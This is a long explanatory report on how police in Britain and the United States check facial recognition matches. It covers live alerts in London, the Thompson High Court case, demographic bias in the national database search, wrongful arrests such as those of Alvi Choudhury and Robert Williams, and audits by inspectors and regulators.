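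Computer Weekly treats this as a form of automation bias, but an officer could behave this way without trusting the software much. Suppose the officer compares the two pictures and thinks there is an even chance that they show the same man. A short conversation would settle it, and letting a violent suspect walk away would be hard to explain later, so the officer stops everyone who can't be ruled out. In signal detection theory, the officer's criterion has moved a long way towards "same", while their ability to tell faces apart may be unchanged. The force has changed its policy since the review, so the review is out of date on accuracy, but officers still have an incentive to stop people before they are sure of a match.

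Later research looked at where suspicion comes from. A patrolling officer who recognises someone uses their own memory and judgement, but with live facial recognition, the system makes the match before the officer is involved. Fussey, Bethan Davies and Martin Innes argued in 2021 that the technology frames and primes suspicion, and that officers then act "more akin to intermediaries" who interpret a computer's suggestion.

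The watchlist also contributes, because it singles people out based on general categories in police records, which the three call "bureaucratic suspicion". Senior officers confirmed to a House of Lords committee in December 2023 that they choose images by crime category, without assessing the threat each individual poses. An officer at the van who checks only whether someone is the person on the list does not review whether that person should be on it.

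Police in England and Wales may ask anyone questions, but nobody has to answer unless officers have reasonable suspicion that they were involved in a crime. In a 2025 paper, Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argue that a facial recognition alert alone does not amount to reasonable suspicion, because the match can be wrong. If they are right, the first conversation after an alert is voluntary, though that may not be obvious to someone facing several police officers beside a marked van.

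In evidence to a Lords committee in 2021, Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens warned that deference to the software could in practice automate a decision that people still regard as human. They asked for monitoring of how often, and in what circumstances, officers decide against the system's advice.

### What the London figures leave out

The force's published figures don't provide that monitoring. The table compares those figures for the year covered by the force's last annual report with those for most of 2026. The 2026 totals are sums of the entries for individual deployments. A few entries contain errors, so the larger numbers are rounded.

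| | September 2024 to September 2025 | 6 January to 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | over 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 | about 2,880 |
| False alerts | 10 | 17 |
| False alerts as share of alerts | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Arrests | 962 | about 1,500 |
| Arrests as share of alerts | 46% | 52% |

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that, of the ten people falsely flagged in the earlier period, officers did not stop four. They spoke to the other six for under five minutes each and arrested none of them.

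So the check at the screen prevented at most four of ten mistaken stops. It may have prevented fewer, since officers can also lose someone in the crowd. With only ten cases, the underlying rate could plausibly range from about 12% to 74%. In Western Australia, by the commissioner's account, the check prevented none of nine.

Both results look poor compared with the laboratory experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, in which untrained volunteers caught 79% of difficult false matches. The comparison is unfair to the officers, partly because the police thresholds are probably stricter, which should leave harder false matches. Also, an officer who stops someone may only want a closer look, whereas a volunteer who answers "same person" has made a final judgement. But if the stop is part of the check, the check cannot work until a member of the public takes part in it.

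The 2026 record doesn't show how many people officers stopped after a false alert. Like Greater Manchester's register, it divides true and false alerts into "confirmed" and "unconfirmed", but it doesn't define the terms. It lists all 17 false alerts as confirmed and about 50 true alerts as unconfirmed.

This is odd, because if an officer compared the two images, decided that they showed different people and let the person walk on, the natural way to record the alert would be "false, unconfirmed". Either officers hardly ever reject an alert at the screen, or the force records those rejections somewhere else. The unconfirmed true alerts may have been for people whom officers never reached, since on many of the days when they occur, the outcomes also add up to one or two fewer than the alerts.

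The number of false alerts would stay low even if every unconfirmed true alert had been false. The total for 2026 would then rise to nearly 70, or about 2.3% of all alerts.

The record also has a "no action" column, with about 1,050 entries. Officers can't have been rejecting a false match in most of these cases, because there were only 17 false alerts. In Tooting on 26 March, for example, all 15 alerts were recorded as true, and 12 ended in no action. At King's Cross on 15 April, the system raised eight alerts, one of them false. Officers made seven arrests and took no action once, presumably for the false alert.

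A likely reason is that many people on the list are not wanted for arrest. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders after alerts and found three in breach of their conditions. The software had also identified the other 27 correctly, and they had kept to their conditions as far as the force reported. The same column could also include correct alerts that an officer wrongly rejected, but there is no way to count them.

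The record for 2026 contains no ethnicity figures. For the year to September 2025, BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten false alerts involved black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether that is right depends on who was at risk of a false alert. If half of those people were black, eight or more out of ten would be black by chance about 5.5% of the time, just missing the usual 5% cut-off for significance. If 40% were black, the figure would be about 1.2%. A simple test supports the force only if black people made up roughly half or more of those at risk. That share could be well above their share of passers-by, because a face is more likely to set off a false alert if the watchlist contains many similar faces. Black Londoners could then face more mistaken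 stops even if the software treated everyone equally. Separate figures for the crowd and the watchlist would help settle this.

### Shaun Thompson and his brother's face

The misidentification that led to the High Court case happened on 23 February 2024, before the period in the table. Shaun Thompson, a black man in his thirties who volunteers with a group helping young people affected by violence, was walking near London Bridge when the software matched him to an image of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned him and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

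That outline comes from the High Court's summary. Big Brother Watch, the civil liberties group that supported Thompson's case, adds that the stop lasted more than 20 minutes, that he showed several identity documents, and that officers inspected him for scars and tattoos. Thompson said in a statement afterwards that "my bank cards and passport weren't enough" (Computer Weekly, *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*).

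A brother is about the worst case for a check that relies on faces, because a family resemblance can mislead the officer as well as the software. Two checks make a system much safer only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the software wrongly flags one passer-by in 100,000. The officer sees only people who have already fooled the software and might accept half of them, so one passer-by in 200,000 would be stopped by mistake. If the officer wrongly accepted only one in 100 of them, as with random strangers, the rate would be one in ten million.

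Tests of passport officers by White, Kemp and colleagues showed that seeing someone in person helps with identification less than one might hope. Height, build and skin colour might show that an unrelated person is not the one on the watchlist, but a brother may share those features.

A passport didn't end the stop at once, possibly because checking one is another face comparison. The document is good evidence that a man called Shaun Thompson exists and looks like the photograph, but the officer still has to judge whether the man holding it is the man in the picture. A wanted man carrying his brother's passport might pass that test. Bank cards usually have no photograph. Fingerprints tell brothers apart, which may be why officers kept asking for them. Scars and tattoos can too, if police have a description of the wanted man.

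This makes the officers' doubts easier to understand, but it doesn't justify the threat of arrest. If Yeung and Li are right, the alert alone did not oblige Thompson to cooperate. By the time of the threat, the burden of proof had in effect moved to him. The officers had started by assuming he was the man on the list, and he had to produce evidence strong enough to change their minds.

Police files may have held better evidence. Information Rights and Wrongs' *JR of Met's Live Facial Recognition Policy dismissed* quotes the judgment as saying that Thompson's brother was on bail, suspected of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson. The case papers should therefore have named Thompson as the alleged victim. An officer who could read them on the street would have learned the name of the wanted man's brother, which might have exposed the mistake without another look at Thompson's face.

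The Metropolitan Police later paid Thompson a settlement in response to his claim for damages, according to Big Brother Watch.

### What the High Court decided

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, also asked the High Court to rule on the force's policy. Two judges dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026).

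The European Convention on Human Rights allows police to interfere with private life, free expression and assembly only "in accordance with the law" or as "prescribed by law". To meet that standard, the rules must be public, clear enough for people to foresee how police will use them, and strict enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The claimants accepted that police may use live facial recognition in principle, but argued that this policy left officers too free to choose where, why and against whom they used the technology. They also argued that the policy defined a crime hotspot so loosely that the definition covered most of London. They pointed in particular to the policy letting officers use "operational experience" to help designate a hotspot.

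The judges instead read "operational experience" as the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge, which officers had to apply together with crime data and intelligence. The policy also limited who could go on a watchlist, required senior approval and made officers assess whether each deployment was proportionate. The judges said the law requires a policy to keep discretion within clear enough rules, not to remove it entirely. They found the policy materially different from the South Wales policy that the Court of Appeal had rejected in 2020.

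The judges also refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy could cover, because the technology's reach or effectiveness did not settle the legal question. The refusal hurt the claimants, whose argument relied partly on the policy's practical reach. But it followed from the legal question, since a policy can apply to a large area and still contain clear rules.

The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had broken its statutory duty to consider equality. They raised discrimination only in passing, and the court said a properly evidenced challenge on that ground might succeed. The court also said it was not concerned with the merits of facial recognition as a policing tool. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, concludes that the case's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

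Two of the omissions matter for the human check. The rules the court examined mostly govern decisions taken before the cameras go on, such as who goes on the watchlist and where the van parks. The case was not about how carefully an officer must compare two faces or how soon a mistaken stop must end. The court also looked only at the September 2024 policy, which did not exist when officers stopped Thompson. It held that neither claimant's Convention rights had been breached, but it was not asked to judge how those officers behaved.

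Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, said the judgment "shows that fairness, accuracy and accountability were part of the design from the beginning". His claim about accuracy goes too far, given what the court said about merits. Thompson said he planned to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. No decision on an appeal is known so far.

### Essex and the alerts that never come

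A human check can also miss problems, as Essex Police's experience illustrates. The force stopped using live facial recognition because of possible bias, and an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, made the pause public in March 2026. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the last deployment was on 26 August 2025. Essex used software from the Israeli company Corsight, but critics had complained that the force's equality assessment relied on tests of other companies' algorithms.

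Essex commissioned two studies of its system, and both came out in March 2026. Researchers at Cambridge University found that the system was more likely to recognise men than women, and significantly more likely to recognise black participants than those from other ethnic groups. The National Physical Laboratory also found that the system was most likely to match black men correctly and least likely to match white men correctly, but the difference in its test was not statistically significant.

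The results of the two studies differ less than the force's descriptions suggest. The force said the first showed potential bias and the second showed no bias of statistical relevance, but in both studies the system recognised black men well. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the groups were treated equally, because the test may have been too small to rule out chance.

This bias affects correct matches. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the Cambridge study, explained that an offender who passes the Essex cameras is more likely to be identified if they are black. In a hypothetical example, 100 black and 100 white people on the watchlist walk past, and the system recognises 90 of the black people and 80 of the white people. Officers could check all 170 alerts perfectly and would still stop more black people than white people, because they would never hear about the people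 the software missed. Reviewing alerts can't correct this imbalance. Police have to test the software to find it, for example with volunteers on a separate list.

Essex Police said they had worked with the supplier to review the results and seek a software update. They said they had also sought another academic assessment and revised their procedures, and were confident they could start again.

### Few errors, many stops

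The police defend the London system by citing its results. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, Rowley reported 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in the previous year, and more than 2,100 arrests in total. The people arrested included suspects in rape, domestic abuse and child sexual offences. At the 2025 Carnival, officers arrested a man who had been wanted for almost ten years for harassing a woman. The force also says that 85% of Londoners support its use of the technology.

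The low error count is fairly credible. Police recorded about one false alert for every 270,000 faces in 2026. The National Physical Laboratory's worst case was one in 6,000, with a smaller watchlist. The stricter threshold used in 2026 probably explains part of the difference.

Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged in the annual report were not wanted for arrest. The published totals are consistent with that, since 1,115 of the 2,077 alerts did not lead to an arrest. By mid-October 2026, the share without an arrest had fallen to just under half. Most of these people were on the watchlist for a reason, and checking that a sex offender is obeying a court order is a legitimate police task. But the false alert rate does not measure how many people officers stopped and then let go, or how those people experienced the stop.

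The two sides also mean different things by an officer's decision. The police see it as a safeguard that no one is arrested because of an alert alone. Their record supports this, as none of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 led to an arrest. Thompson's complaint was about what happened before any arrest. Carlo says the technology turns people into "walking ID cards". Her objection would remain even if every alert were correct, because the cameras check everyone who passes.

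On the evidence so far, officers correct more errors by talking to people on the street than by comparing images. In 2024–25, officers comparing images failed to reject six of the ten false matches, but those who stopped the six people released them all within five minutes. That is a much better result than Thompson's, although the six may not have included anyone mistaken for a brother, as he was. Correcting errors this way depends on officers being willing to believe the person they stop.

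From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police tested cameras fixed to street furniture in Croydon, in south London, instead of on vans. LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital* reports 173 arrests. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, which raised one false alert, according to Computer Weekly's report on the expansion. The force plans to install fixed cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026 and to extend them across the city from 2027. Biometric Update reports that the plan includes the newly pedestrianised Oxford Street.

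Officers monitor the fixed cameras remotely, and the force switches them on only when other officers are in the area to respond. A remote operator sees only what the cameras show, while an operator in a van can also see the person who set off the alert and speak to a colleague nearby. If a remote operator tells a patrol that the match looks good, the patrol may find it harder to reject the match, because both the system and the operator have endorsed it, even though both relied on the same pictures. Training could prepare officers for this, but the Information Commissioner's Office found that the force was not refreshing its live facial recognition training or officially recording who had completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

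## Retrospective searches by British police: two checks before an arrest

Officers who run a retrospective search have more time than those who answer a live alert. The person in the picture has already left, so officers can compare faces and look for other evidence without the risk of someone slipping away. But they can't speak to the person on the spot. In London, short conversations on the street cleared up the false live alerts that officers had not caught on screen. After a retrospective search, officers may not speak to the person until after an arrest.

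### From a still to a suspect

British police forces share the Police National Database, an intelligence system that has had a face search since 2013. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of its software, the database holds about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain. The face search algorithm comes from Cognitec, a German company.

An investigator starts with a picture from a shop camera, a doorbell or a phone. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* explains that officers can choose between frames, crop them and enhance their quality. Human judgement therefore affects the result before the software compares any faces. The software then returns a list of candidates from the database. A trained operator compares them with the picture and either rejects them all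 or passes a match to the investigating officer, who compares the faces again. The Home Office treats every match as intelligence, not evidence, and requires investigators to look for corroboration before they act on it.

As with live alerts, looking at the same two photographs again adds little protection against a lookalike, and the investigator already knows that the software suggested the match and a trained colleague accepted it. Corroboration can add new evidence, such as a phone record that places the suspect near the crime. It is especially important because choosing from a candidate list is hard. In the experiment by White and colleagues, passport officers who did similar work got only about half of their lists right.

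### How often the software offers the wrong person

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the database's algorithm on photographs of 401 people, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. Researchers searched for these faces among about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs. The database contained another picture of the same person in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, where any candidate was therefore wrong.

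The software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for someone in the database. Without a threshold, it also returns a list of candidates when the person isn't in the database. A match threshold removes candidates whose similarity scores are too low, which may leave the list empty. The table shows how often the software returned the right person at each threshold, and how often it returned at least one false candidate when the person was absent. The groups refer to the person in the submitted picture.

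| Threshold | Right person returned | False candidate: all | White | Asian | Black | Men | Women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 7.3% | 18.7% | 38.5% |
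| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 23.2% | 41.7% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, searches for black women who weren't in the database returned a false candidate 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for white women and 0.4% for black men. The rate was higher for Asian men (5.3%) than for Asian women (3.0%), but that difference was not statistically significant. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false candidate, but the software failed to return the right person in 8% of searches overall and in 17% of searches for black men.

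A false match puts an innocent person in the database at risk, not the person in the submitted picture, and the two usually belong to the same group. The researchers estimated who would be falsely matched if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian men would be about 7% of the people searched for but 27% of the top-ranked false candidates. White men would be about 69% of the people searched for but 29% of the false candidates. The real imbalance may be smaller, because the test database held equal numbers from each group, while the national one probably holds many more white men and therefore more white lookalikes.

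In other ways the test was easier than police work. Its faces were large and sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and its database was about a hundredth the size of the national one. If errors were spread evenly, the 0.2% rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to nearly 20% in the national database. As with live watchlists, this is only a rough guide, but the percentages in the table are probably too low for a national search.

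### The threshold police raised and then lowered

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the test. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy between forces, ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision. Wilding and Boffey reconstructed these events from the council's documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the council told chief constables about the increase in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again later that month.

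The fall to 14% doesn't show how many good leads police lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct matches by only about seven percentage points. In police use, three-quarters of the searches that had produced a potential match no longer did. Many of those potential matches may have been false. Some were probably right but had low scores, because a blurred image from a shop camera resembles even the right custody photograph less closely than a clear one would. Biometric Update notes that police inspectors later reported that the higher threshold had reduced both false positives and successful matches. To know whether the change was worthwhile, police would have had to follow up a sample of the lost matches and count how many led to the right person.

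The current threshold is secret. The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

The lower threshold creates more work for the people checking the results. At about 25,000 searches a month, a 56% return rate means that 14,000 searches produce candidates to examine, compared with 3,500 at 14%. Operators now have to reject false candidates that the higher threshold would have filtered out.

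Reviewers also have to make up for the software's bias. Suppose police ran 1,000 searches for black women and 1,000 for white women, none of whom were in the database. At the laboratory's rates for a threshold of 0.8, the software would return false candidates in about 99 of the searches for black women and one of those for white women. If reviewers accepted 21% of them, as volunteers did with the hardest pairs in the study by Edakoth and colleagues, about 21 searches for black women would end in a false match, and hardly any for white women. Reviewers who are equally good with both groups reduce the number of mistakes but don't change the ratio between the groups. The laboratory didn't test whether police operators do any better, because human review was outside the scope of its study.

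The Home Office defended the system by saying that people are involved at every step and that trained officers review results before any further action. Pete Fussey, who reviewed the Metropolitan Police's early live trials, replied that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. There is a case for the lower threshold, since a candidate is only a lead and a missed burglar may burgle someone else. But that case holds only if officers can reject the extra false candidates, and when police chiefs lowered the threshold, no published measurement showed that officers could.

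The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

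### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

About a month later, on 7 January 2026, two officers from Hampshire arrested the wrong man for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes. Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, was working at his parents' home in Southampton when they took him away in handcuffs. He had never been to Milton Keynes, which is more than 100 miles away according to his solicitor and 80 according to the BBC's *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing*. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but police held him for nearly ten hours and released him at two in the morning.

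Thames Valley Police, the force investigating the burglary, had searched the national database with a still from security footage. The search matched the burglar to a photograph of Choudhury from 2021, when he was a student in Portsmouth. Police had arrested him after someone attacked him on a night out, then released him without further action. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that he described the man in the footage as about 18, with lighter skin, a bigger nose, smaller lips, different eyes and no facial hair. Choudhury, who has a beard, said curly hair was the main thing they had in common.

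The officers compared the burglar with a photograph of Choudhury at about 21, in which he may have looked closer to an 18-year-old than he does now. That makes the mistake easier to understand, but the photograph's age was also a reason to find out what he looked like in 2026 before arresting him. Gould (2026), in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, lists it among the warning signs that police missed, along with the distance and the lack of any criminal convictions. None of these proves innocence, but a search of the whole country can turn up a lookalike anywhere, so a candidate with no known link to Milton Keynes needed more supporting evidence than one who lived nearby.

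Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful or that racial profiling had influenced it. The force said the arrest was based on the "investigating officers' own visual assessment" that Choudhury matched the man in the footage. This is meant to show that people made the decision, and they probably did, but their assessment was only another look at the photographs. In its statement, the force mentioned no other evidence tying Choudhury to the burglary.

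The force also told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Both explanations can be true, since the software may have returned him as a match because of its bias and the officers may then have accepted the match. An officer added that there was no need to raise the case for wider learning, because the use of facial recognition was already under review at a strategic level.

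Choudhury says officers at the Hampshire station laughed when he asked whether the suspect looked like him, and that the Thames Valley officers who came to interview him said they knew he wasn't the man once they had compared the pictures. If so, several people saw the mistake within hours, but the officers holding him were waiting for another force to decide. In London, the officer who meets the person can end the stop, but Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that Choudhury waited in a cell for the investigating force to arrive.

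He is claiming damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. Police have now taken a second photograph of him, and he fears it will lead to more false matches.

Wilding and Boffey found in the police chiefs' documents that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. That was weak reassurance if nobody was systematically looking for such arrests. In January 2026, South Wales Police paid damages to a black man whom officers had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match and held for 13 hours.

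### What the inspectors found

At the Home Secretary's request, HM Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, examined retrospective searches. Its inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 and reported in November. They found that experienced investigators generally knew they had to corroborate a match, but some less experienced ones treated it as evidence. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, they also found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action".

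A small number of cases at seven forces can't establish a national error rate. But Biometric Update reports that less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches, so the people who most often receive matches tend to be those who understand them least. UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that some officers made the comparison harder by submitting blurred pictures or frames with several faces.

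Audits ought to catch such problems. Forces must examine 1% of their search records, but figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council show that few could demonstrate that they had:

| What the force did | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
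| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

The inspectors found that two of the 43 forces audited the correct number, but ten others audited more than they had to, so 12 met the minimum. The other 31 didn't show that they had met it, though some of the 22 with missing or incomplete returns may have done the work without reporting it.

The inspectors could not say for certain whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Forces often lacked the information to judge how well their searches worked, even though together they make more than 300,000 requests a year. The inspectors described record-keeping as inconsistent, so Big Brother Watch went too far in saying that police "aren't even logging" their use of the technology. Still, someone who becomes a suspect through an unrecorded search would struggle to find out why.

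In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS also calls the searches a valuable and proportionate tool when police use them appropriately. They help officers identify suspects within seconds, as well as missing people and the dead, and reduce the need to circulate pictures of suspects in media appeals. The inspectors found sound policies and safeguards at some forces, and singled out West Yorkshire Police's FaceReveal software, which manages and analyses searches, as effective.

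The Home Office published a survey of database users alongside the report. Nearly two-thirds of respondents could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents, roughly 260 people with access to the database, got this wrong or were unsure. Only 779 people replied, 13% of those eligible, and they may differ from the rest, so the results can't be confidently applied to all users.

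The inspectorate made 16 recommendations. Every force should have a policy on these searches by mid-2027, and the police chiefs should decide by the end of that year what information forces must collect about them. Counts of the candidates that operators and investigators reject would be especially useful in helping to assess what each check achieves. The Home Office should also have a new national system running by December 2027, with mandatory training. It has chosen an algorithm from the French company Idemia and says police can use it at settings with no significant difference between demographic groups. That should reduce the bias operators have to correct, but investigators will still need to corroborate matches.

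### The Information Commissioner's audits

The ICO audited forces' compliance with data protection law between 2025 and 2026. After five audits it had made 107 recommendations, of which forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. Forces complied better in live facial recognition than in retrospective searches. The ICO gave Greater Manchester Police only a "limited" rating for its searches because the force had no policy for using the national database and had not defined staff roles. It rated West Yorkshire "reasonable".

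Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that Essex Police, which had paused its live cameras over possible bias, got a "high" rating for retrospective searches. These ratings measure whether a force has suitable procedures and follows data protection rules, which the auditors checked by reading policies, interviewing staff and inspecting records. A high rating doesn't mean that operators are good at rejecting wrong faces.

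Data protection rules affect who can end up on a candidate list, because an innocent person whose picture is no longer in the database can't become a false candidate, however poor the later checks are. The inspectors found that searches included custody images that forces should already have deleted. Sampson's *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards* reports that the ICO found one force keeping pictures of people without a charge or conviction for too long. Sampson points out that more than 14 years have passed since the High Court gave the Metropolitan Police a reasonable period, to be measured in months, to revise its policy on keeping such images.

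The ICO's audit of the Metropolitan Police came out in November 2026. The force got a "reasonable" rating for both live and retrospective facial recognition, but the ICO labelled three of its 18 recommendations on retrospective searches urgent, compared with none of its 11 on live use. The auditors wrote that the force's data protection officer "appears to be detached from the oversight and management" of retrospective searches, and they could not confirm that investigators follow the rules on how long to keep submitted pictures.

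Biometric Update reports that staff told the auditors they search the force's own system, Reveal, first and turn to the national database only if Reveal finds no match. The force had not properly documented this process. Under this process, a wrong match in Reveal could lead to an arrest without appearing in the national database's search figures.

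## Face matches and wrongful arrests in the United States

American police describe a face match much as British police do. They call it an "investigative lead", which can point detectives towards a suspect but can't justify an arrest. The US Constitution requires probable cause for an arrest, which is roughly a reasonable belief, based on facts, that the person committed the crime. The New York Police Department (NYPD) says it "cannot and will never make an arrest solely using facial recognition technology", according to ABC7 New York's *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, which runs a face database that 221 agencies can search, says results are never "matches".

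Much of this rule is department policy, so officers who ignore it have not necessarily broken the law. A judge decides in each case whether the evidence amounts to probable cause.

### Five people who could stop a wrong arrest

An analyst runs the search and picks a candidate. A detective is supposed to look for other evidence and may show the candidate's photograph to a witness. A prosecutor decides whether to bring charges. If police ask for an arrest warrant, a judge decides whether to issue it.

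These five people don't all have the same information. The detective can check where the suspect was on the day of the crime, but the judge normally sees only the detective's written account. If the detective writes that police have identified the suspect but doesn't explain how, the judge can't know that the name came from software. The later checks therefore depend heavily on the detective's honesty and thoroughness.

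In January 2025, The Washington Post investigated how often detectives corroborated facial recognition matches. It identified 75 police departments that used the technology, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. According to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*, 17 of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23, across 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime.

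That is 65% of the departments with usable records. The share of all 75 could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the departments without usable records did the same, to 89%, if all of them did. The 75 may also not be typical of American police. Departments that keep detailed records and give them to reporters may be more careful than the rest.

The Post included a department among the 15 if it had made even one uncorroborated arrest. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, concludes that officers "routinely ignore protocol". The Post's figures show that uncorroborated arrests were widespread among departments that kept good records, but not how routine they were in any one department. They also don't show how many of those arrests were mistakes, since police can arrest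 the right person on poor evidence. The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests and suggested that they were probably a small sample.

### Robert Williams and the line-up

In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. A Michigan State Police analyst ran a still from the shop's camera through face recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams, a black man who lived in a nearby suburb. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reproduces both pictures and notes that a person would struggle to tell whether they show the same man.

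A Detroit detective put Williams's photograph in a line-up with five others and showed the line-up to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She picked Williams, though she had seen the theft only on camera footage. A magistrate signed a warrant, and in January 2020 police arrested Williams at home. "My daughters can't unsee me being handcuffed and put into a police car," he said later. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case.

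The contractor described as a witness was really another reviewer comparing a face with the same poor footage. Even a victim who saw the offender in person may add little evidence. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness mistakes at Iowa State University, points out that a search with a grainy image is very likely to find people who closely resemble the suspect. A victim who sees those pictures is then very likely to identify someone, even if the identification is wrong.

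A line-up mixes the suspect's photograph with photographs of people police know to be innocent, called fillers. Suppose a witness shown six photographs picks the suspect 60% of the time when the suspect is the offender. If the suspect is innocent and looks no more like the offender than the fillers do, the witness may still pick someone 60% of the time, but only one in six of those picks will be the suspect, which is 10% of all line-ups with an innocent suspect. The witness is therefore six times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. If the detective put the chance of guilt at 50% before the line-up, picking the suspect raises it to about 86%.

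Now suppose the software chose the suspect from millions of faces because of a resemblance to the offender. If the suspect is innocent, the witness might still pick them 50% of the time, because no filler looks as much like the offender. The witness is then only 1.2 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one, so the identification raises an even chance of guilt to only 55%. The percentages are invented, but they show how a sincere and confident witness can repeat the software's mistake. The match and the identification rest on the same resemblance, so a detective who treats them as separate evidence counts it twice.

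Police can reduce this effect by choosing fillers who look as much like the offender as the suspect does, but that also makes the real offender harder to pick out. The Federation of American Scientists notes that in some cases officers have made matters worse with suggestive remarks that prompted witnesses to confirm the software's result.

### Fargo: two departments and one match

In April and May 2025 a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that an investigator from neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on one of the fake cards through Clearview AI's facial-recognition software. The software returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. Clearview claims to have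 more than 70 billion face images scraped from the internet.

West Fargo police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match, according to Lipps's lawsuit (Attack of the Fanboy, *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?*). But Fargo police also received the match, and Detective Lucas Heck sought a warrant. If the lawsuit is right, only West Fargo police treated the match as a lead that needed corroboration.

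FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports that Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, later said his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had run a face search on surveillance photographs as well as on the fake card. The bank's cameras had filmed the woman who took the money, but the photo on the card could have been of anyone, so even a correct match to the card would not have identified her.

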